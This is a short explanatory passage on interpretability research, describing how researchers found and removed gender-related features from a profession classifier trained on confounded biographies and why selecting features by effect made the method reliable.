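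*Sparse Feature Circuits* by Marks, Rager and colleagues (2025) reports another success, in a task closer to explaining film reviews. The researchers trained a classifier to distinguish professors from nurses by their biographies, using training data in which all the professors were men and all the nurses were women. The classifier relied heavily on gender. The researchers identified the features that most influenced its output, and a person looked at the texts that activated each feature and judged whether it was relevant to the profession. When they switched off the irrelevant features, the classifier became much better at recognising professions in biographies where gender was no longer a clue.

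This procedure avoids two of the problems that make low-impact concepts misleading. The researchers selected features by their effect before anyone interpreted them, so a feature that only accompanied the prediction was unlikely to be selected. They also removed the unwanted features together, so one gender feature couldn't make up for the loss of another. The labels still described what activated the features, but that was what the person needed to decide whether a feature responded to gender. The measured effect had already shown that the classifier used it.
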